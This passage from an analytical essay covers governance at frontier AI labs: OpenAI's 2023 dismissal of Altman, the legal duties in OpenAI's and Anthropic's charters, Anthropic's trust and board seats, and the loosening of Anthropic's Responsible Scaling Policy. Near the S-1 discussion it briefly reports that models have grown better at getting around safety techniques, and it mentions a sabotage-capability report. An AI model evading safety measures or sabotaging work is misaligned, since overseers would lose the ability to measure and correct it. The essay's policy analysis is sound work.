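- his claim that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, needed no safety review

Four of the six concern safety oversight, but none was a refusal to slow down. The focus on safety can still be consistent with WilmerHale's account if the directors worried less about any particular model than about whether they could believe what Altman told them about it.

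The dismissal shows what happened when OpenAI's board gave an order that most of the company refused to accept. Because the dismissal was not a case of one firm restraining itself, it cannot show whether rivals would have taken advantage of a slower OpenAI.

### Could the work have moved to Microsoft?

To continue OpenAI's work elsewhere, its staff would have needed computers, money and the right to use what they had already built, all of which Microsoft could provide. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power, and Musk's lawyers said in a filing quoted by Heath that the companies' 2023 agreement also gave it rights to all of OpenAI's intellectual property except artificial general intelligence. Nadella testified about what would have happened if OpenAI had imploded: "It all just doesn't disappear." Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*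 reports that he also wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from going to Google or to Musk's company xAI.

Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, estimated in a text message that the move would require $25 billion to pay employees for their OpenAI equity, or $29 billion with Sutskever's shares. The larger figure is about twice the $13 billion that Microsoft has invested in OpenAI in total. Roberto Tallarita, in the article that Jotwell reviewed, had described hiring Altman and his team as a way of "buying" OpenAI without paying its shareholders, but Lightcap's figures suggest that employees who held shares would have been paid well for them. The nonprofit would have kept legal control of a company with almost no employees.

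Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" for the directors, because it made the staff's threat much more credible and gave Altman more leverage. When executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission, Toner replied, in Sutskever's recollection, that it would be consistent. This position is not absurd for a charity meant to benefit humanity. If its directors came to believe that their lab was dangerous, closing it might be the best thing they could do. The board had the legal power to let OpenAI collapse, but this would have achieved little if the same people had gone on building the same systems at Microsoft, whose directors answer to shareholders.

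Nobody knows how many people would have left. Signing a letter is easier than changing jobs, and the new lab would have needed time to start work. If OpenAI was ahead of its rivals, even a few months of disruption could have slightly delayed progress at the frontier. The board therefore had the power to interrupt the work, even if it could not end it.

The employees' motives are also uncertain. *Amoral Drift* emphasizes their stake in future profits, and many of them stood to lose a lot of money. Sutskever held about $4 billion in vested shares, but he testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity and had changed sides because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed. He had an obvious reason to deny a financial motive. But people can also leave a lab out of loyalty to their colleagues or their project, so limiting their equity would not necessarily keep them there.

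### Could a better-prepared board have won?

The directors handled the dismissal badly. WilmerHale found that they had acted within their authority but in a hurry, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had expected his removal to ease the company's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilize the company. Toner confirmed at the trial that they had consulted neither Microsoft nor any other investor.

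Sutskever blamed the rush on the board's inexperience. He had written the directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", but most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, and he had not checked her accounts with the other people involved. He conceded that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety review that Altman was accused of lying about. He had not expected the staff to feel strongly about the dismissal either way.

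Murati's behavior is the best evidence that the process mattered. She shared many of the board's complaints about Altman, and Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her testimony that he would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Yet she wanted him back. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports her testimony that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". She had supplied much of the directors' evidence, and they had just promoted her. If they could not keep her support, they had little hope of persuading everyone else. Their short public statement also left room for others to give their own account of the dismissal. McCauley said the directors heard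 that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

Some of the board's secrecy was hard to avoid. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought that Altman, if he knew about the discussions, "would just find a way to make them disappear". A wider inquiry would have involved employees who reported to Altman, and losing a single vote would have ended the attempt. A board that distrusts its chief executive may have to choose between acting in secret, which looks arbitrary, and consulting people, which gives the executive time to organize. Even so, the directors could have prepared a fuller explanation, secured Murati's support for the dismissal itself and called Nadella before the announcement. Nadella called the affair "amateur city" and complained that he could never get a clear answer from the directors.

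The two explanations are hard to separate because each depends on the other. The board's poor preparation helps explain why so many staff wanted to leave, and Microsoft's offer explains why their anger decided the outcome. With a better case, the board might have kept enough staff to survive, but it would still have needed their consent, which the company's legal structure did not require and could not guarantee.

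The board might have found it even harder to win employees' consent for a slowdown. Those who signed the letter rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to consider safety, so a clear explanation on those grounds might have persuaded few of them. But a delay of a few weeks is a much smaller imposition on employees than the loss of a popular leader. OpenAI's safety committee later requested two delays, according to its chair, and no employee revolt is known to have followed.

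The number of places where staff can go also matters. In 2023 Microsoft, a wealthy partner with its own computers and rights to OpenAI's technology, was willing to hire the entire company at once. Few labs have such a partner. If Microsoft had been under the same limits as OpenAI, moving there would not have helped staff escape a slowdown, but it would still have let them keep working for Altman, as they were demanding that week.

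## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's charters let directors put before profit

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors used their legal power to dismiss their chief executive, but they could not prevent his return. OpenAI and Anthropic have since rewritten the rules on what their directors must consider and who can replace them. A board at either company may now give up a great deal of money for safety, but the rules offer little guidance on when it should.

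### What company law allows

Even the directors of an ordinary American company can sacrifice a lot of business for safety. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess a decision if the directors informed themselves, had no personal stake in it and honestly believed it would serve the company. A board that held back a model for three months could easily argue that the delay served the company, since an accident might bring lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of customers. The rule would protect the directors even if the delay turned out to be a commercial mistake.

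The reason must be a business one, though. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a defense that Craigslist's directors set up against eBay, a minority shareholder, to protect the site's community-minded culture. The judge held that directors of a for-profit company could not openly pursue a policy of not maximizing its value for shareholders. By the same logic, directors of an ordinary AI company would take a legal risk if they announced that it would permanently accept second place to make the world safer.

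Directors have even less freedom when someone offers to buy the company. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis on Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. Gadinis says Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police public debate.

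A public benefit corporation largely avoids these problems because its directors must balance profit against other interests. Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI's and Anthropic's corporations, doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get. The public benefit is whatever the company names in its certificate of incorporation, the document that legally creates it. Directors meet their duty if they are informed and disinterested and if a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve their decision. A board would probably pass this test whether it gave up a year's growth to make a model safer or released the model on schedule.

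Only shareholders, not the public, can sue to enforce the balancing duty. They must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Anthropic's flotation made suing much easier. In a report that KSL carried as *Who controls powerful AI?*, Reuters expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion. A 2% stake would cost $30 billion at that valuation, but any fund with $2 million of stock can now sue. Such a fund is more likely to complain that the board was too careful than that it was too reckless.

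### OpenAI's rule for safety decisions

OpenAI's directors follow a stricter rule on safety. The company could not easily have restructured in October 2025 if Attorneys General Rob Bonta of California, where it has its headquarters, and Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where it is incorporated, had objected. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions that the two officials extracted before agreeing not to object.

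OpenAI's most unusual concession is in its memorandum with the California Attorney General. The corporation's certificate must require its board to "consider only the Mission" on safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests or any other interest. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity.

Suppose delaying a model for three months would make it safer but cost $5 billion in sales. The directors of an ordinary company would look for a business reason to accept the loss. Anthropic's directors would weigh the $5 billion against the public benefit. OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the $5 billion. OpenAI therefore has the stronger rule on paper for safety decisions, although Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) called Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation a bigger deal than OpenAI's nonprofit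 foundation.

The rule's scope depends on what counts as a safety or security issue, which the memorandum does not define. Releasing a model with dangerous capabilities surely qualifies. But directors could treat the size of the next data center or the pace of research as commercial matters, subject to the ordinary balancing duty. Those decisions may affect the speed of the race more than any single release.

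The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, and the memorandum also provides for a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. Because the committee belongs to the nonprofit, its members owe loyalty to the charity, and the nonprofit must warn the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, explains that Altman or his designee ordinarily first decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after hearing from the internal Safety Advisory Group. The committee has to intervene if it disagrees.

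The nonprofit can also replace the corporation's directors, but the two boards have mostly the same members. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organize the campaign against the restructuring, pointed this out in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. At the time, Kolter, the committee's chair, was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the corporation's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records a promise that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors would not sit on the corporation's board. Christiano became the second in September 2026, and he attends the corporation's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

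The others must take annual training on their separate duties to the two boards. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law expert, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement is better than earlier proposals, but she doubts that directors who serve on both boards can ignore the money. "It's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits," she said.

Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen went further in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That was too strong even then, because the nonprofit's board had dismissed Altman two years earlier, though it could not keep him out. Kolter's later testimony about the delays his committee had requested is better evidence against Weissman's claim.

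A public official can enforce OpenAI's promises more easily than Anthropic's balancing duty. California's attorney general can take a dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court. The nonprofit must give him 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the corporation's control or mission, and he can hire experts to review the change at the nonprofit's expense. But the officials who enforce the terms could also agree to loosen them. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable price, he would not be surprised if the company asked them to do so. OpenAI has since delayed going public.

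### Who controls Anthropic's board

Anthropic became a listed company on November 19, 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which described the company to investors, states on the cover that the Long-Term Benefit Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" a majority of Anthropic's directors. This is accurate, but the trust has firm control of only three of the seven seats.

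| Seats | Who chooses the director | Who can stand in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The trust | Nobody, in the normal course |
| Three | Shareholders, with the founders casting 50.1% of the votes | Nobody, if most of the founders agree |
| One | The trust | The board's nominating committee, and then the employees |

The seventh seat could decide a divided vote. According to Ortutay, the trust nominates this director but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. The committee can refuse a nomination, or the director's removal without cause, and send the question to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, sits on the committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on nominating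 committees but exempts companies that a single shareholder controls, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board.

Suppose the trustees wanted to slow Anthropic down and the founders did not. The trustees could replace their own three directors if those directors refused to act. The founders' three directors would vote against a slowdown, so the trustees would need the seventh. If they tried to install someone new, the committee could object and the staff would decide. In 2023, OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees would have a formal vote, which might settle the dispute without a mass resignation, but the trustees would probably lose it if the founders were popular.

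The empty seat on the trust's side has already affected who could win a board vote. In early October, before the flotation, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, counted three directors chosen by the trust, three chosen by shareholders and one vacancy among the trust's four seats. The chief executive broke ties under the rules at that time, so he could have won any vote that split three to three. The trust could have outvoted him if all its seats had been filled.

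The founders' own power comes from a single share of "Class F" stock, held through a holding company that the seven of them own. It carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, apart from the trust's directors. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders cannot agree, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's stock, and that it disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Anthropic warned ordinary shareholders that until then they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting stock.

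This protects founders who want to be careful very well from investors who don't, but it does much less to restrain founders who want to go fast. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as their share lasts, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. He expects the trust to take over once enough founders leave.

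Its choice between safety and growth would then depend on who the trustees are. They select their own successors. The four trustees in October 2026, with one place vacant, were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz calls this a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The trustees may have plenty of the "cognitive distance" that Tallarita wanted, but they would rely heavily on Anthropic's staff to explain the technical risks. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for such a role was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

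The trust has no expiry date, but a large enough majority of stockholders can change it, and the required majority grows over time. Its designers called it "a kind of modest experiment" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The trust agreement is not public. Even if the trust lost its special share to someone with no commitment to its purpose, Anthropic's directors would still owe the balancing duty.

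The trust has a role in approving Anthropic's risk reports, but it acts mainly by choosing directors. Gadinis points out that it cannot make everyday decisions for them. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. But Frazier had seen no explicit requirement that management bring a decision on a dangerous model to the board. OpenAI has at least put in writing that a named committee can stop a release.

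### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that intends to put safety before profit has a reason to tell investors early, because shareholders who knew this when they bought will find it harder to complain later. Anthropic told investors about its balancing duty and named its public benefit, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". It described the trust as a way to ensure that the company "responsibly balances its goals", but it did not promise in either phrase to put safety first.

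Anthropic was franker about the danger, warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts about 69,800 words in the risk section, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

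Anthropic sounded more like its competitors when it described what it would do about these dangers. In Mowshowitz's reading, it played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and made clear that it would not slow its development alone. Its central plan is to have AI improve AI, and it told investors that it would lose to rivals if it failed to do so.

The company's financial commitments also limit how far directors can use their legal freedom to slow down. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts the company's cash at $131 billion, less than a third of that. A delay of a few weeks would hardly matter, but a board that held back revenue for a year or two might have trouble paying for data centers the company had already ordered, even if no shareholder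 sued.

### Google, Meta and SpaceX

The boards of Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have no publicly known instruction to put safety first, or even to balance it against profit. Google printed its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in its 2004 IPO prospectus, but Ortutay notes that it was not legally binding. Directors at these companies can delay a model for business reasons, but they would find it harder to defend a lasting sacrifice of market position for the public's sake.

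In practice the founders matter more than this legal difference. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, Musk controls SpaceX, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control Alphabet. A founder with a majority of the votes can replace directors who try to slow the company against his wishes. He could also protect directors who slowed it with his approval, since other shareholders could not vote them out. Anthropic's founders have much the same protection, so Anthropic differs from these companies in its trust and the public purpose in its certificate.

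### Slow down or stay ahead?

A director who takes her public duty seriously still has to work out what it requires. Dario Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. Two directors who hear that estimate could honestly disagree about whether serving humanity requires their lab to stop or requires the most careful lab to stay in front.

Anthropic has given people reason to expect each of these policies. *What could be more topical on the EAF* includes a critic's claim that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier and would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released models that it described as frontier models. Its legal purpose does little to settle which policy was right, because neither the 2021 version nor the present one mentions speed or rivals.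 The 2021 version, quoted by Willison (2026), committed the company to developing AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and the present one refers to humanity's long-term benefit.

OpenAI's instruction to consider only the mission leaves the same gap. It stops directors from weighing lost sales, but they may still treat losing the lead as a safety concern if they think a rival would build AGI less safely.

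A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the case for pausing depends on a director's opinion of her rivals. It assumes, as Armstrong and his co-authors did, that only the winner of the race can cause a catastrophe. If her lab continues at full speed, it has a 70% chance of winning, and if it wins, its AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the lab pauses to improve its safeguards, those chances fall to 40% and 6%.

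| Danger if a rival wins | Total risk at full speed | Total risk with a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 10.6% | 9.6% |
| 15% | 11.5% | 11.4% |
| 20% | 13.0% | 14.4% |

A director should vote to pause if she thinks a rival's AI would be less than about 15% more dangerous than her own lab's, and to carry on if she thinks the difference is larger. Nobody can measure the danger from a rival's future AI to within a few percentage points. She will mostly hear about it from executives who founded or joined the lab because they thought they would do better than the others. If directors at every lab accept that their own lab would do better, each board can decide that its public duty is to race.

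One clause in OpenAI's charter, a 2018 statement of principles separate from its certificate of incorporation, does give directors a direction. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for precautions. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any other project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

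Such a promise could do more than a pause, because it removes a competitor. In Gan's model, two labs race much less hard than three. The merger with Anthropic that OpenAI's directors discussed in November 2023 might have had a similar effect. But the clause lets OpenAI judge whether a rival shares its values and is careful enough, and how close the rival is to success. The clause also has no effect while OpenAI believes it is ahead. When several labs are within months of each other, each can believe that it is the one the others should help.

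The clause still has some official standing. The California Attorney General's memorandum requires OpenAI's corporation to publish the charter and describes it as the principles the corporation will use to carry out its mission. The attorney general could cite these terms if OpenAI ignored the promise, but they are much weaker than an order to stop competing. OpenAI's nonprofit must give 21 days' notice of certain changes listed in the memorandum, but amending the 2018 charter is not one of them.

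## Anthropic's scaling policy: copied by rivals, then loosened because of them

The charters at OpenAI and Anthropic leave directors to decide when their lab should slow down. Anthropic also had a written rule in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, which promised a pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Other labs then published similar policies. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the promise, arguing that a pause by one careful lab could leave the world less safe.

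### The promise to pause

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. When a model reached a certain capability, such as helping someone with a science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to apply the matching level. ASL-3 includes classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous content and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

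In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The promise concerned absolute risk, the total chance of catastrophe from a lab's model, whatever other labs do.

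The policy always had an exception. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 it widened the exception considerably. Anthropic could now loosen its restrictions if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, provided Anthropic also made a serious case to the US government for regulation. This clause, which Williams and Freund found in a footnote, made the whole policy conditional on rivals more than a year before Anthropic dropped the promise.

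Anthropic never had to choose between pausing and using the exception. In May 2025 it could not tell whether its models had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic (2026) later judged the cost reasonable. The company therefore built safeguards sooner because of its promise, but nobody learned whether its board would have stopped a training run.

Some early changes to the policy had nothing to do with competitors. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had made its teams test often instead of thoroughly. It had also missed a deadline by three days. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the dangers in question did not depend much on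 the few employees able to steal a model.

### How far the idea spread

Anthropic counts other companies' reaction among the policy's successes, writing that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, eight months after the policy. According to Williams and Freund, 11 companies had followed Anthropic by early 2026.

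Governments took up the idea too. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, among them Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish frameworks of this kind. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company set for itself. So even the promise to pause was spreading, at least on paper. California's SB 53, a law passed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but leaves most of the content to them. The state can fine developers that don't comply.

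Anthropic published first, and Williams and Freund write that many companies modeled their frameworks on its policy, but the labs also had common influences. The nonprofit evaluator now called METR had helped develop the idea of a scaling policy and promoted it to the whole industry. The British government asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. OpenAI announced in October 2023, five weeks after Anthropic's policy appeared, that it was working on its own framework, so it may well have started before Anthropic published. And once 16 companies had made the Seoul promise, that promise could explain later frameworks without Anthropic's example.

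Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how one lab's practices can spread to others without government involvement. He writes that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, and he gives no figures to support his account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates name a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much the practice matters in hiring.

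Imitation probably explains part of the spread of safety frameworks, especially their shared structure of thresholds and matching safeguards. This is evidence against a strong version of the single-firm argument, which holds that rivals ignore or exploit a lab's restraint. However, the policy the rivals copied had not yet delayed an Anthropic model. Publishing a framework and building classifiers are small sacrifices compared with giving up several months in a close race. The spread of these frameworks shows that labs will follow one another in taking precautions that require little sacrifice, but it is weak evidence about whether they would follow a lab that stopped.

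Another weakness of SB 53 is that it gives companies a reason to promise less, since the state can fine them for breaking their own frameworks. Anthropic meets its obligations under the law through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so it can change its scaling policy without necessarily changing the commitments California can enforce.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind reserve the right to do

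The exceptions spread along with the frameworks. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. It said they would protect society only if all relevant organizations provided similar protection, and that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. It did not specify how many labs would have to fall short, or by how much, before it could relax its safeguards.

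OpenAI was more precise in April 2025. Its clause applies if another developer builds or releases a system with high or critical capability in an area that OpenAI tracks, such as biological weapons, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then reduce its own safeguards in that area, but only if it

- judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
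- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

This sets a minimum for OpenAI's safeguards that Google DeepMind's wording lacks, but the minimum depends on the least careful lab that has reached the threshold. If one company released a dangerous model with almost no protection, OpenAI could reduce its own safeguards to slightly more than that, provided it judged that the overall risk would hardly change. The requirement to announce the change may restrain OpenAI more, because it would have to explain the decision to customers, employees and regulators.

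By the spring of 2025, all three leading labs had a clause about careless rivals. Anthropic's broad clause came first, but that doesn't prove the others copied it, since each lab faced the same competition. When Anthropic rewrote its policy the following year, its two main rivals had already stopped treating their safeguards as unconditional.

### Version 3.0

Anthropic's board approved the rewritten policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Under the company's rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board then consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto, and decides whether to approve them. The same directors could therefore have either enforced the promise to pause or removed it.

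Anthropic explained the change in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as a response to a collective action problem. It had previously promised to keep its own models' absolute risk acceptable, whatever others did. But society cares about the combined risk from all developers. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It said this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

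This is almost exactly the single-firm argument, adopted as policy by a lab whose directors have more freedom than most to reject it. However, the argument was a forecast, since Anthropic had not paused and watched rivals overtake it before dropping the promise.

Anthropic gave other reasons too. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce clear evidence of danger that it could use to persuade governments and competitors to act. But its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, and the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Federal policy had meanwhile moved toward competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards that stronger models would need looked impossible for one company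 to achieve alone. The research organization RAND considers SL5, a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible" to reach.

Anthropic's solution was to divide its safeguards into those it plans to adopt whatever happens and those it recommends to the whole industry. The two differ most for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic itself plans to keep records of all critical development work, use AI to search them for threats, test its models' alignment systematically, and pay for ambitious security research. For the industry, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, up to and including the chief executive.

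A detail in the industry column shows why a common rule can be less demanding than acting alone. A lab acting alone has to defend its model weights against every capable rival, but labs in a credible safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats.

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, including ASL-3, but weakened its promises about the future. SL4, a RAND standard designed to prevent theft by state-level attackers, went from a promise to an industry recommendation. Anthropic also stopped promising an "affirmative case", a document explaining how it had reduced the risk from models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher.

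The timing of that last change looks suspicious. On February 10, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the entry-level researcher threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It published a report on the model's capacity for sabotage as a precaution. Version 3.0 then replaced the threshold with a higher one, which removed a burdensome obligation that Anthropic was close to facing. Competition explains only part of this, since writing an affirmative case would not have required a pause.

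### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic did not abandon delay altogether. In an appendix it made competitor-contingent commitments, which are promises to take a safety measure only if the relevant rivals take it too. It put them alongside a promise for the opposite case, in which it is far ahead. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective since July 8, contains these terms:

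| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, as needed, until it does |
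| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

A model is "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold for automating AI research. The promise for a lab in the lead makes sense given the earlier calculation of a six-month pause, because Anthropic would use up its lead on safety work and then resume development.

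However, the lead has to be clear. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's remark that American frontier labs are "rarely more than a few months apart". If that gap is normal, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that no competitor will "soon" have a similar model.

The promise to match careful competitors is also hard to trigger, because it applies only if all of them can show that their safeguards are strong. A single reckless or secretive lab releases Anthropic from the obligation. If four rivals were close to the frontier and each independently had an 80% chance of showing this, all four would succeed only 41% of the time.

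Anthropic has made no binding promise to delay in a close race in which some rival is careless, the situation that worries people most. It writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing even then, and since April 2026 its policy has made explicit that it remains free to do so. The board would have the authority to pause, but no rule would require it to.

Both the old exception and the new commitments depend on what rivals do, but they have different defaults when that is uncertain. Until 2026, Anthropic needed to know that a rival was careless before it could relax, whereas now it must tighten only if it has strong evidence that rivals are careful. Since labs know little about one another's unreleased models and internal safeguards, Anthropic will usually follow the default, which is now to continue.

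### Absolute and marginal risk

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all now allow some reasoning based on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what other labs would create anyway. This reasoning can be sound, but it can also let every lab excuse its own risks by pointing to the others, as two examples with invented numbers show.

In the first example, five labs each create 2 points of risk. Each point is a 1% chance of catastrophe, and the points add up. Each lab looks at the 8 points the other four will create and decides that 2 more is a small addition to an already dangerous world. All five go ahead, creating a total of 10 points of risk.

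Each lab's arithmetic is correct, but the 8 points it compares its own 2 with come from four other boards that have excused themselves in the same way. If all five boards had judged 2 points unacceptable in themselves, the total would have been zero. The comparison with 8 should not have reassured any of them, because a lab that stayed out would still have removed 2 points.

In the second example, one lab pauses and removes its own 2 points of danger from the total of 10, leaving 8. If a share *m* of its activity (its customers, staff and investment) moves to a rival whose work is twice as risky, the rival adds 4*m* points, and the total becomes 8 + 4*m*. The pause reduces the total danger only if *m* is less than one half.

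More generally, if the rival is *r* times as risky as the lab that pauses, the total is 8 + 2*rm*, and the pause reduces risk only if *m* is less than 1/*r*:

| Share of activity that moves | Rival equally risky | Rival twice as risky | Rival three times as risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 25% | 8.5 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| 75% | 9.5 | 11 | 12.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 12 | 14 |

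If a lab's rival is no more dangerous than the lab itself, a pause cannot raise the total risk, even if all the lab's activity moves to the rival. So a board that refuses on safety grounds to pause has to believe that its rivals are more dangerous and that a lot of activity will move to them. How much moves depends on the kind of pause. Customers can switch to another model in a day, researchers take longer, and a data center full of a lab's own chips may not move at all. A two-month delay in training probably shifts much less activity than a year without new products.

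The calculation leaves out two possible benefits of a pause. Rivals may also slow down, as they did in some of the race models, and the lab may use the time to make its model safer. The calculation also leaves out Anthropic's main worry, that a lab that falls behind will lose its influence over everyone else's safety.

### When the directors have to approve

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report that assesses the dangers of its models and explains why it has decided to continue. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before sending it to the board and the trust, so the directors learn about the decision after management has made it.

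Marginal risk changes the procedure. If Anthropic decides that the industry's absolute risk is high and partly justifies going ahead by its small marginal contribution, the report must also cover four subjects:

- how its capabilities and safeguards compare with competitors'
- how that comparison affected its judgment
- what benefits come from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

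If the marginal argument plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. This gives the trust a direct vote on a safety decision, in addition to its power to elect directors.

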